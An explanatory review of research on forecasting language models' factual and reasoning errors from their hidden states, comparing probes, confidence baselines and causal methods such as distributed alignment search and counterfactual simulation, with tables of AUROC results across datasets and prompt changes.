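In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) compared probes trained to predict a model's errors from its own hidden states with probes trained to predict the same errors from other models' hidden states. They used Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On three factual datasets, the advantage of using the model's own states ranged from −0.012 to +0.021 AUROC when the other models included a larger Qwen3 model. Most of what these probes detected could therefore be detected from another model's hidden states. Similarly, *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that a language model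 trained on the successes and failures of many models was a better predictor than models trained to predict only their own.

Ashuach and colleagues point out that the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so signals that predict one model's errors also predict the others'. They therefore tested the trained probes on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, the model's own states had an advantage over the other model's of 0.015 to 0.034 averaged across layers, and of up to 0.081 at the best layer. The advantage was near zero in early layers and became reliable from about layer 10 to 15, as expected if it came from retrieving facts. There was no consistent advantage on mathematical questions.

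The result supports a weak model-specific signal. The layer-averaged figures imply that the probes reading a model's own states scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. Selecting questions that exactly one of two models gets right also penalises the rival probes, because any sign that the other model will succeed points to the wrong prediction for the model being tested. Part of the gap may therefore come from the rival probes doing worse than usual.

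### Do probes survive a change of dataset?

Probes have often worked well on one dataset and poorly on another. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that probes applied to the exact tokens of an answer outperformed earlier error detectors, but learned "skill-specific" signals rather than a universal signal of truth.

A layer that separates true from absurd statements may not be the best one for catching a model's own plausible errors. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reproduced an early probe that Azaria and Mitchell trained on template statements, some of them absurd ("The zebra uses flying for locomotion"). Layer 20 of 32 in OPT-6.7B worked best for these statements. For sentences the model wrote itself, the last layer reached an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.68 for the middle layer.

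Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to improve transfer by changing the labels. They worked with three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. After each answer, they added the word "True" or "False", read the hidden state at that word, and trained a probe to predict whether the word was an accurate description of the answer:

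| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | Match |
| Correct | False | No match |
| Wrong | True | No match |
| Wrong | False | Match |

All four combinations were equally common in training. If short answers are more often correct, an ordinary probe could learn to label short answers correct. Here, half of the short answers come with "True" and half with "False", so length alone does not predict the label.

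However, the labels don't remove every shortcut. If 70% of short answers and 30% of long ones are correct, a probe can predict a match whenever a short answer is paired with "True" or a long one with "False", and be right 70% of the time. A linear probe can't easily learn this combination, but a small neural network can, and neural networks gave the best results in this study.

The networks, trained only on TriviaQA, reached 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA. The researchers shuffled the labels 1,000 times to test whether chance could produce such scores, and no shuffle matched the real result. The networks beat ordinary probes in five of these six tests, although the ordinary probes had done better on TriviaQA in two of the three models. Ordinary labels may lead probes to learn a dataset's quirks, which would explain this reversal. But the two kinds of probe also read different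 tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

The PopQA scores are also hard to interpret because the models' responses were often requests to clarify which person a question was about, and the marking counted these as errors. A probe could raise its score by recognising such requests. Bhandari and colleagues compared their probes only with other probes, so the results don't show whether answer probability or popularity would have predicted errors as well.

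*Correctness Is a Direction*, the first version of a paper by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), reported that hidden states contain more information about correctness than the model's behaviour reveals. A direction calculated from 50 questions detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for answer probability. The researchers reversed their conclusion after adding baselines and increasing the number of models from five to 12. The abstract of the revised paper, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, reports that the direction does worse than the model's own output on tests of knowledge, except on TruthfulQA.

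### How much do the internals add?

A signal that loses to confidence on its own may still improve the forecast when combined with it, as SAT Probe often did. The relevant quantity is

gain = AUROC(baseline and signal together) − AUROC(baseline alone)

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured this gain against an unusually strong baseline, which combined the answer, its format, the full text, the prompt, and signals including token probabilities, agreement between samples and stated confidence. They tested a Qwen and a Llama model on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to give the catalogue number of a software weakness or attack technique. The other was a multiple-choice test.

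| Task | Model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue numbers | Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Catalogue numbers | Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice | Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The hidden states were most accurate on catalogue numbers but added least to the baseline there, partly because the baseline was already nearly perfect. In all four rows, the gain was between 14% and 17% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score. Hidden states therefore contributed something on both tasks, but a standalone score of 0.944 doesn't show how small that contribution was.

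The catalogue task is also a poor stand-in for factual recall. Li and colleagues counted an answer as an error only if the number did not exist, so a real number for the wrong weakness was not counted as an error. The same numbers also appeared in both the training and test data, and predicting errors from the number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. The multiple-choice results are probably a better guide to what hidden states can add, although their subject matter is narrow.

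The gain depends heavily on the baseline. When Li and colleagues removed the probabilities and agreement scores, hidden states seemed to add more, but the combined forecast became worse. The baseline also mattered when Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, reached an AUROC of 0.947 under strict marking, while hidden states reached 0.818. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, so the visible text was enough to detect many failures. Marking by keyword overlap had made the probes look better than they were, because it partly rewards the same surface features.

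*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies reasoning problems, finds that hidden states early in a solution add little to a forecast that already includes the question's difficulty. But they still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. An equivalent test for factual recall would sample "Honolulu" and "Chicago" from the same model in response to one question, then check whether the model's internals can be used to identify the right answer. The subject's popularity and the question's wording can't help here because they are the same for both answers.

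### What to shuffle

Researchers often compare a probe with a control probe trained on shuffled labels. If the labels are shuffled across the whole dataset, this comparison can't show whether the probe relies on topics, popularity or memorised names.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more demanding control for a reasoning task. Success rates there differ between positions in the reasoning, so the study shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The control probe can still learn which positions tend to succeed, but nothing about the individual states. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

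selectivity = AUROC of the real probe − AUROC of the control probe

For factual prompts, researchers could train a control probe on labels shuffled among prompts with the same relation and similar page views. If the real probe scored 0.82 and the control scored 0.75, only the 0.07 gap would reflect differences between prompts that are alike in relation and popularity.

Villuri and colleagues argue that a probe should be compared with the information available without internal access, such as the answer's text, the difficulty of the task and the model's output scores. A shuffled control can't replace this comparison, because a probe that merely reproduces the model's confidence would also pass the control.

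### How often a warning is right

AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, but the usefulness of a warning does. If a detector catches a share s of errors, wrongly flags a share f of correct answers, and a share e of all answers are wrong, then

share of warnings that are right = s × e / (s × e + f × (1 − e))

For a detector that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers, 1,000 answers would give:

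| Wrong answers | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 200 | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% |

The detector is the same in every row. Many published tests resemble the first row, because the models are weak or because researchers balance right and wrong answers, as Bhandari and colleagues did in training and largely did in testing. A model that is wrong once in 20 answers resembles the last row. For half of its warnings about that model to be right, the detector would have to flag only about 4% of correct answers while still catching 80% of errors.

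Cheang and colleagues' last-token probe caught 87% of LLaMA's unassociated errors, the easiest kind to detect, and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. If one answer in 20 were wrong, and every error were of this kind, only 38% of the probe's warnings would be right. That may be good enough for deciding when to run a web search, where a false alarm does little harm, but not for deciding when to withhold an answer.

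### What a win or a loss says about recall

According to the recall account, training on many documents about a person should produce a fuller representation of that person, which should help the model extract the right attribute and give it a high probability. Popularity roughly measures the number of documents at the start of this process, and confidence measures the probability at the end.

The account can be correct even if measuring enrichment doesn't improve a forecast that already uses confidence. Suppose weak enrichment causes the "Portland" error by leaving the model to spread its probability over many cities. Weak enrichment then lowers confidence, so a forecast that includes confidence may gain nothing from a measure of enrichment. If the measure does improve the forecast, it must reflect something that the output probabilities do not. That makes it more useful, but the account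 doesn't predict such an improvement for every kind of error.

Popularity is a stricter test of the account. Page views are a crude measure of what a model has read about a person, so some equally popular people should still have weaker representations than others. If the account is right, the model should make more mistakes about those people. If a sound measure of enrichment did not predict errors among equally popular people in a large sample, that would count against weak enrichment as a major cause of errors. Brzezinka's results favor the account, but they concern familiarity rather than enrichment itself.

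If an ordinary probe predicts errors better than a measure of recall, this shows only that the hidden states contain more information about errors than the measure captures. The extra information may concern the topic, the type of question or the subject's fame. A worse result for the probe is also inconclusive, because even if the recall account is correct, a probe can learn the wrong features and fail on new data.

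The most direct test would apply a fixed measure of recall to the disagreements that Ashuach and colleagues studied, where two models read the same question and only one answers correctly. The subject's popularity, the topic and the wording are then identical for both models. If the account is right, the correct model will usually have the stronger enrichment, relative to what is normal for that model. Ashuach and colleagues used trained probes, whose small advantage shows that model-specific information exists but not that it comes from enrichment or extraction.

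## Do causal signals still forecast errors when the prompts change?

Ordinary probes often do worse on a new dataset. One remedy is to measure only the parts of a model that have been shown to determine its answer. If the model uses the same parts to answer reworded prompts, a signal from those parts should still forecast its errors.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used prompts a model had answered correctly to locate the parts that causally affect its answers, then used those parts to forecast errors on prompts in a different format.

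### Locating the country of a city

The method starts with a high-level causal model, a short description of how a system might solve a task, in which each variable determines the next. One of the tasks is to name the country a city belongs to:

city → country → answer

Under this description, changing the middle variable from Japan to France should change the answer to "France", even though the prompt still names a Japanese city.

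To test this, researchers have to find where the network carries the country. It is unlikely to be a single number, so they look for a subspace, a set of directions in the model's internal state. They check a candidate subspace with an interchange intervention, which copies its contents from one run of the model into another. For prompts about Osaka and Lyon, the intervention is

new state = Osaka state + P × (Lyon state − Osaka state)

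where P keeps the part of the difference that lies in the subspace and discards the rest. Suppose a state had only three numbers and the subspace were the first of them. If the Osaka state is (4, 7, 1) and the Lyon state is (−2, 3, 6), the new state is (−2, 7, 1). The model then finishes the Osaka prompt from the new state. If it answers "France", the intervention has worked.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compares this to debugging. A programmer pauses a program at a breakpoint, copies in a variable's value from another run, and checks whether the output changes to match.

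Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the subspace by adjusting its directions until swapping their contents produces the answers that the high-level model predicts. Huang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 pairs drawn from 1,024 correctly answered prompts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. If 90 of 100 swaps give the right country for the city that supplied the value, the accuracy is 0.9.

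In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the search found the country represented at the last token of the city's name, in layers 13 and 14 of 32. This is where an enriched subject should appear under the recall account. The subspace had 1,024 dimensions, a quarter of the model's state at that position, so it may well carry more than the country.

### Counterfactual simulation

The main forecasting method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the value found in a new prompt leads to the answer the model gave there. For a new prompt about Lyon, it has four steps:

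1. Run the prompt and record the model's answer.
2. Save the contents of the country subspace at "Lyon".
3. Insert them into several verified prompts, which ask about other cities and which the model has answered correctly.
4. Count how often the verified prompts now produce the answer recorded in step 1.

With k verified prompts, the score is

score = (number of verified prompts that switch to the model's answer for Lyon) / k

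Suppose the model answered "France" and the answers to 9 of 10 verified prompts switch to "France". The score is 0.9, so the method predicts that the model's answer is probably right. If the model answered "Suriname" but the same 9 answers switch to "France", the score is at most 0.1 and the method predicts an error. Computing the score doesn't require knowing which country Lyon is in, because the switched answers are compared with the model's own answer.

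The method can therefore detect both failures in the recall account. If enrichment is weak, the inserted state should contain no clear country, and the verified prompts should give mixed answers. If enrichment works but extraction fails, the verified prompts should agree on a country that differs from the model's answer. But if the model has learned the wrong country for a city, the verified prompts should repeat the mistake, and the answer will pass the check. Errors based on association can pass for the same reason. If a model places Trois-Rivières, a city in Quebec, in France because of its name, the state at the name could encode "France" and the verified prompts could agree with the wrong answer.

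The calculation needs no examples of errors, only correct answers for DAS and the verified prompts. But Huang and colleagues also used marked errors to choose settings, because their validation sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The method takes more computation than a probe. With 16 verified prompts, the number Campos and colleagues used, each forecast takes 16 extra runs of the model.

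Value probing avoids those runs. It trains a classifier on correctly answered prompts to identify which country the subspace contains, then uses the probability of the most likely country as its score. A low score means the contents don't clearly match any country. The score doesn't depend on the model's answer, so if the subspace clearly contains France but the model answers "Suriname", value probing gives a high score and misses the error.

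### Ten changes of prompt

Huang and colleagues tested five tasks. Besides the city task, which comes from a dataset called RAVEL, the model had to:

- pick out the name that appears only once in a short story (IOI, for indirect object identification)
- decide whether a price lies within a given range (PriceTag)
- answer multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU)
- pretend not to know the Harry Potter books when asked where a passage comes from (UnlearnHP)

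They fitted every method on one prompt format and applied it to two altered formats per task. They chose alterations that noticeably reduced the model's accuracy, so the results don't represent all rewordings. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In the table, "confidence" is the probability of the answer's first tokens, and "best older signal" is the highest score from any version of confidence or any probe placed without causal evidence:

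| Task | Change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Best older signal | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | New currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| PriceTag | Typos | 96% → 80% | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.875 |
| IOI | Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| IOI | Reworded | 98% → 71% | 0.650 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
| RAVEL | Japanese format | 90% → 86% | 0.874 | 0.908 | 0.939 |
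| RAVEL | New example cities | 90% → 78% | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU | Options named "Alfa", "Bravo" | 65% → 60% | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.765 |
| MMLU | Misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP | Longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.626 | 0.931 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP | Reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation ranked first on eight of the ten changes. Huang and colleagues report that it improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. That figure is in percentage points, as counterfactual simulation averaged 0.862 and confidence, the best older signal overall, averaged 0.723. The lead falls to 0.06 if the comparison uses the best older signal for each change, but this is a harsh comparison because nobody could have known in advance which older signal would do best.

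The lead over the best older signal is also uneven. It averages 0.14 on PriceTag and IOI, where the model can apply a rule to information in the prompt, but only about 0.015 on the other six prompt changes. So most of the lead comes from tasks that don't depend on recalling facts.

Counterfactual simulation differs from a probe in where it measures and how it uses the measurement. To separate the effects of these two differences, Huang and colleagues also trained an ordinary correctness probe at the position of the causal variable. On PriceTag, IOI and RAVEL, this probe beat a probe at the end of the prompt under all six changes, by 0.11 on average. On MMLU and UnlearnHP, the causal variable is at the end of the prompt, so the two probes use the same position and score almost the same. The four changes on those two tasks therefore can't show whether causal positions are better.

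Value probing did less well, with an average of 0.745.

### When both examples come from Suriname

Each RAVEL prompt is a list that pairs an example city with its country, then names another city and leaves its country blank. In this original format, counterfactual simulation reached an AUROC of 0.924 (0.908 when scored by whole answers, as in the table above), a probe at the end of the prompt reached 0.895, and confidence reached at most 0.836.

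For the "new example cities" test, Huang and colleagues used two example cities from the same country. When both were in Suriname, counterfactual simulation scored 0.931, the probe at the city's name 0.917, and the best confidence measure 0.739. Confidence may have scored lower because the examples led the model to repeat "Suriname" confidently for cities elsewhere. The country subspace would still contain the city's actual country, so comparing it with the answer would reveal the error.

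Suriname was the hardest of seven countries they tried:

| Country of both examples | Model's accuracy | Best version of confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| China | 88% | 0.902 | 0.916 |
| Italy | 87% | 0.911 | 0.929 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

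(The main results give 78% accuracy for the Suriname test, but the scores are the same.) Confidence works about as well as counterfactual simulation when the examples barely affect the model, but gets worse as they cause more errors. Counterfactual simulation stays between 0.916 and 0.947. This stability is the best evidence in the study that a causal signal can help with factual recall, though counterfactual simulation leads by 0.19 only in the worst case and by an average of 0.06 across the seven countries.

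The test changes the format of the prompts but probably not the cities. Each sample contained 4,096 prompts for training, validation and testing, and RAVEL has only 3,125 cities, so some cities must have appeared more than once. The errors probably came from a smaller group of cities, because the model was right about 90% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe random splits and don't mention keeping each city in a single split. A correctness probe at the city's name could therefore have memorised which cities the model gets wrong, which may explain part of its score of 0.917. Counterfactual simulation is less exposed to this because neither DAS nor the verified prompts use errors.

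How well counterfactual simulation forecasts errors also depends on how answers are compared. On the original RAVEL format with Llama-2-13B, it scored 0.877 when it checked whether the whole country name matched, but only 0.608 when it used the probability of the first tokens. The best confidence measure scored 0.649. Matching whole answers is easy for countries but harder for prompts that can produce many kinds of answer.

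### Why control over an answer may not forecast errors

Huang and colleagues conclude that on memorisation tasks, including RAVEL and MMLU, confidence predicts errors best, followed by correctness probes. Their RAVEL scores don't fit this well, because counterfactual simulation scored higher than confidence in the original format and under both changes. The MMLU scores fit better, with confidence at 0.810, the probes at 0.804 and counterfactual simulation at 0.785 in the original format.

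The reason is that the causal model for MMLU covers only how the language model selects the position of an option, since exam questions on law and algebra share little except their format. The causal model can detect a failure to turn a choice into the right letter, but it has no variable for the knowledge behind the choice. If the language model wrongly selects the second option and then answers "B", the check does not detect the error.

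A state can also strongly affect the answer but be a poor predictor of whether it is correct. Some early states in the study had high interchange accuracy but forecast errors poorly in new prompt formats. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these states easily whether or not its final answer is correct. For example, swapping an early representation of "Lyon" for one of "Osaka" would change the answer, but the model can represent the name "Lyon" correctly and still get the city's location wrong.

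Huang and colleagues report in their paper that, in the original formats, representations with higher interchange accuracy generally forecast errors better, but this relationship disappears as interchange accuracy approaches 1. In a poster, they make the stronger claim that interchange accuracy "reliably predicts" correctness.

Interchange accuracy can be misleading about the mechanism, because the search for a subspace may find directions that push the network outside its normal range and produce the expected answer by an unusual route. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) looked for such cases on simple language tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, standard DAS produced only 2 such cases among the 808 successful swaps at the position where they occurred. When the experimenters barred the search from using the top component of the activations, or the top four, 30–32% of its successes on one task were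 suspect. The low count for standard DAS is reassuring on these tasks, but a successful swap still needs checking.

Signals without causal evidence can transfer too. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to classify bracket sequences, using data that fitted more than one rule. They observed the models' attention patterns without intervening on them, and these patterns predicted how the models would treat new kinds of sequence. Causal evidence may still be useful for choosing where to measure.

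### What can carry over to a new subject?

A mechanism that applies a rule can reuse it on different prompts. For example, a model that can compare prices in dollars can make the same comparison in pounds. Facts are different, and the fourth post in Google DeepMind's *Fact Finding* series argues that this difference limits what a mechanism can explain.

The post defines a pure memorisation task as one in which known examples don't help with new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't help anyone work out Donovan Mitchell's team. The answer is determined by features specific to one athlete or a few closely related ones, rather than by features many athletes share, such as the first name George.

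The team had narrowed the lookup of athletes' sports to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, but couldn't explain how these layers performed it. They argue that a pure memorisation task can't be explained in terms of meaningful intermediate steps. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and the network adds up the outputs of thousands of such neurons. The only complete description would be the table of names and sports.

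If the argument is right, even a perfect description of how a model looks up the countries of Osaka and Lyon wouldn't show whether it has stored the right country for a third city that researchers haven't examined.

Counterfactual simulation can still work without an explanation of the lookup, because it relies on what happens afterwards. A model has to retrieve Japan for Osaka and France for Lyon separately, but it can represent both results in the same subspace and read them out in the same way. That format can carry over to an unseen city. A researcher can then check whether the model clearly retrieved a country and whether its answer matches that country, although neither check shows that the stored country is correct.

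Rules of thumb can also carry over to new prompts. Few real tasks are pure memorisation, and Google DeepMind notes that the cultural origin of a name might give a model some information about an athlete's sport. Similarly, a city's name may suggest its country. Such clues help a model guess, and a detector can learn where the guesses tend to fail. But a forecast based on these clues may fail when they fit the new subjects less well, as with cities that follow different naming conventions.

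To test which parts carry over, researchers could run DAS on cities from some countries and forecast errors on cities from others. Counterfactual simulation might still work, because the model itself processes the inserted state. Value probing would work less well, because its classifier has no category for a country it never saw in training.

### Extensions in 2026

Campos and colleagues adapted both causal methods to programming. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote programs, then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each program was correct. The researchers forecast whether this verdict was right. They fitted the signals on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested them on the other two languages, using different programming problems for training and testing:

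| Signal | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen, the causal methods' performance fell much less than the probe's when the language changed. Value probing beat the best non-causal signal for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042 (95% interval ±0.021). For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead. No signal for verdicts transferred reliably between a set of algorithmic puzzles and a set of practical tasks. Both causal methods scored below 0.5 for Qwen when transferred from the puzzles to the practical tasks.

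Even the gain on Qwen came mainly from recognising problems that the model judged unreliably. When Campos and colleagues compared verdicts on different solutions to the same problem, the probe and both causal methods each scored about 0.62 in new languages. Estimates of how familiar a subject is to the model have a similar weakness.

Value probing matched counterfactual simulation on Qwen, although it had done far worse on RAVEL. The position of the variable probably explains the difference. In the programming task, the subspace is at the last token, from which the model produces its verdict, so the verdict is unlikely to differ from the subspace's contents. On RAVEL, the country is encoded at the city's name, and the model still has to extract it.

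The study also found that strong control over an answer does not guarantee good error forecasts. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the subspace changed the verdict as intended in 91–95% of cases, but value probing there scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in new languages, no better than with random subspaces. Two earlier layers gave better forecasts, although swapping worked in only 54–64% of cases. A state that switches the verdict between "Yes" and "No" can do so equally well whether the verdict is right or wrong, so it need not help forecast errors.

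Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, returned to factual questions with a different intervention. They used a newer method related to the logit lens to find the word that the last ten layers most often favoured before the answer. They then pushed the model's state towards or away from that word in small steps until the answer changed. The margin is the smallest push that changes the answer, and calculating it doesn't require answers marked as right or wrong. They expected errors to have smaller margins.

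Wrong answers had smaller average margins than correct ones in all 15 combinations of three models and five datasets. The margin forecast errors with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.74 on PopQA and 0.71 to 0.75 on TriviaQA. The models' token probabilities forecast errors better on both datasets for every model, with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83. Adding the margin to those probabilities improved the forecast in 11 of the 15 combinations, but made it worse for all three models on medical exam questions.

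A fixed threshold for the margin would not transfer well between datasets. Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers on TruthfulQA averaged a margin of 0.137, more than twice the 0.058 for its correct answers to medical questions. A threshold that suited one dataset would miss most errors or flag most correct answers on the other. Further training can also change the margin without making answers more accurate. After Komanduri and colleagues trained a Qwen model on facts about selected subjects, its average margin rose by 0.018 for those subjects and by 0.016 for others, although accuracy on the others barely changed.

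A competition announced in July 2026 sets a harder task (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*). Entrants examine a model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem and forecast whether it will also solve altered versions. The final test uses 30 unpublished problems that entrants never see. In the organisers' first trials on sample data, a probe on the model's internal states was right up to 58% of the time and a confidence-based classifier up to 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.
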